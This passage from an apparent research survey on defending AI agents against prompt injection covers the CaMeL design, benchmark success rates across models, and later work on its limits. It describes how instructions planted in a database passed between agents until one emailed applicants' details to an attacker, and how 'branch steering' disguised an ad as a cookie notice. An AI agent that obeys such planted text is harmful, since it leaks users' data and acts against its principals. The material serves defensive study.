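3. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a security policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the action.

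Someone who plants an instruction in the chat cannot add a step to the program, however many persuasive techniques the instruction combines, because the planning model never reads the chat. The planted text could still make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's, so CaMeL also needs policies.

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs of this kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, but they turned the policies off, so their results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Each success rate is based on 949 cases.

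| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The attacks came with the benchmark, so the zeros alone are weak evidence that CaMeL would stop an adaptive attacker. A better reason to trust them is that CaMeL tracks where information comes from, so rewording an attack does not help if the policies are correct. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attack texts, also found CaMeL to be the most effective defence overall.

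This protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 multi-agent tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In AutoDojo's tests without attacks, CaMeL reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of five models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence on a typical AgentDojo task.

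The loss of performance is greater when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model prepared for what might appear on the screen before seeing it. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The strongest models kept up to 57% of their usual performance.

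### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test exploited how the agents passed information to each other. In a demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data, and that agent copied it into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

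Here the interaction effect appeared in the defences. Each agent was secure when tested alone, but the system failed when the agents worked together. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has this weakness. Their extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter prevents untrusted data from entering the instructions. This version lowered the success rate on the 112 tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

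An attacker can also misuse steps that the plan already contains, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. For example, a plan for browsing the web might include closing any cookie notice that appears. If an attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie notice, the agent will follow its plan exactly, click on the advertisement and end up on the attacker's website. Policies are little help here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

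Ordinary CaMeL policies also examine one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole plan before it runs. Their program converts the plan into a map of everything the agent might do and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network before confirming the alert about it. The check covers every order of steps the plan allows, but only for rules someone has written down. It can also reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

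### Repairing a defence quickly

If some attacks are bound to succeed, a defender can try to limit how long each one works. In *rapid repair*, the defender watches for successful attacks, collects a few examples and updates the defence. For instance, the defender could use a language model to write many variations of the observed attacks, then retrain a filter on those variations.

The benefit depends on how quickly attackers find new attacks. If they find one every 30 days and each repair takes two days, the system is vulnerable about 7% of the time, but if they find one every day, it is always vulnerable. Repairing KataGo against the original cyclic attack took up to five months, and an attacker that was trained further still won almost half its games.

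Repairs would last longer if developers could use observed failures to find others, and Wan and Wang's results offer some evidence that this is possible. Using failures recorded on three other models, Wan and Wang found about 70% of the affected questions for the Qwen models within ten combined tests, compared with about 30% when they tested the strongest changes first. Most of the model calls went into building the record, which took 327,000 to 420,000 calls. They also drew their picture and question changes from a fixed collection, but an attacker can respond to a repair by looking for changes outside that collection.

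Rapid repair is a reasonable choice when a few successful attacks do little harm and the defender can see them happen, but not when one success would be disastrous. It also works badly for models that anyone can download, because attackers can practise unseen on their own copies and the defender cannot update copies that people already have.
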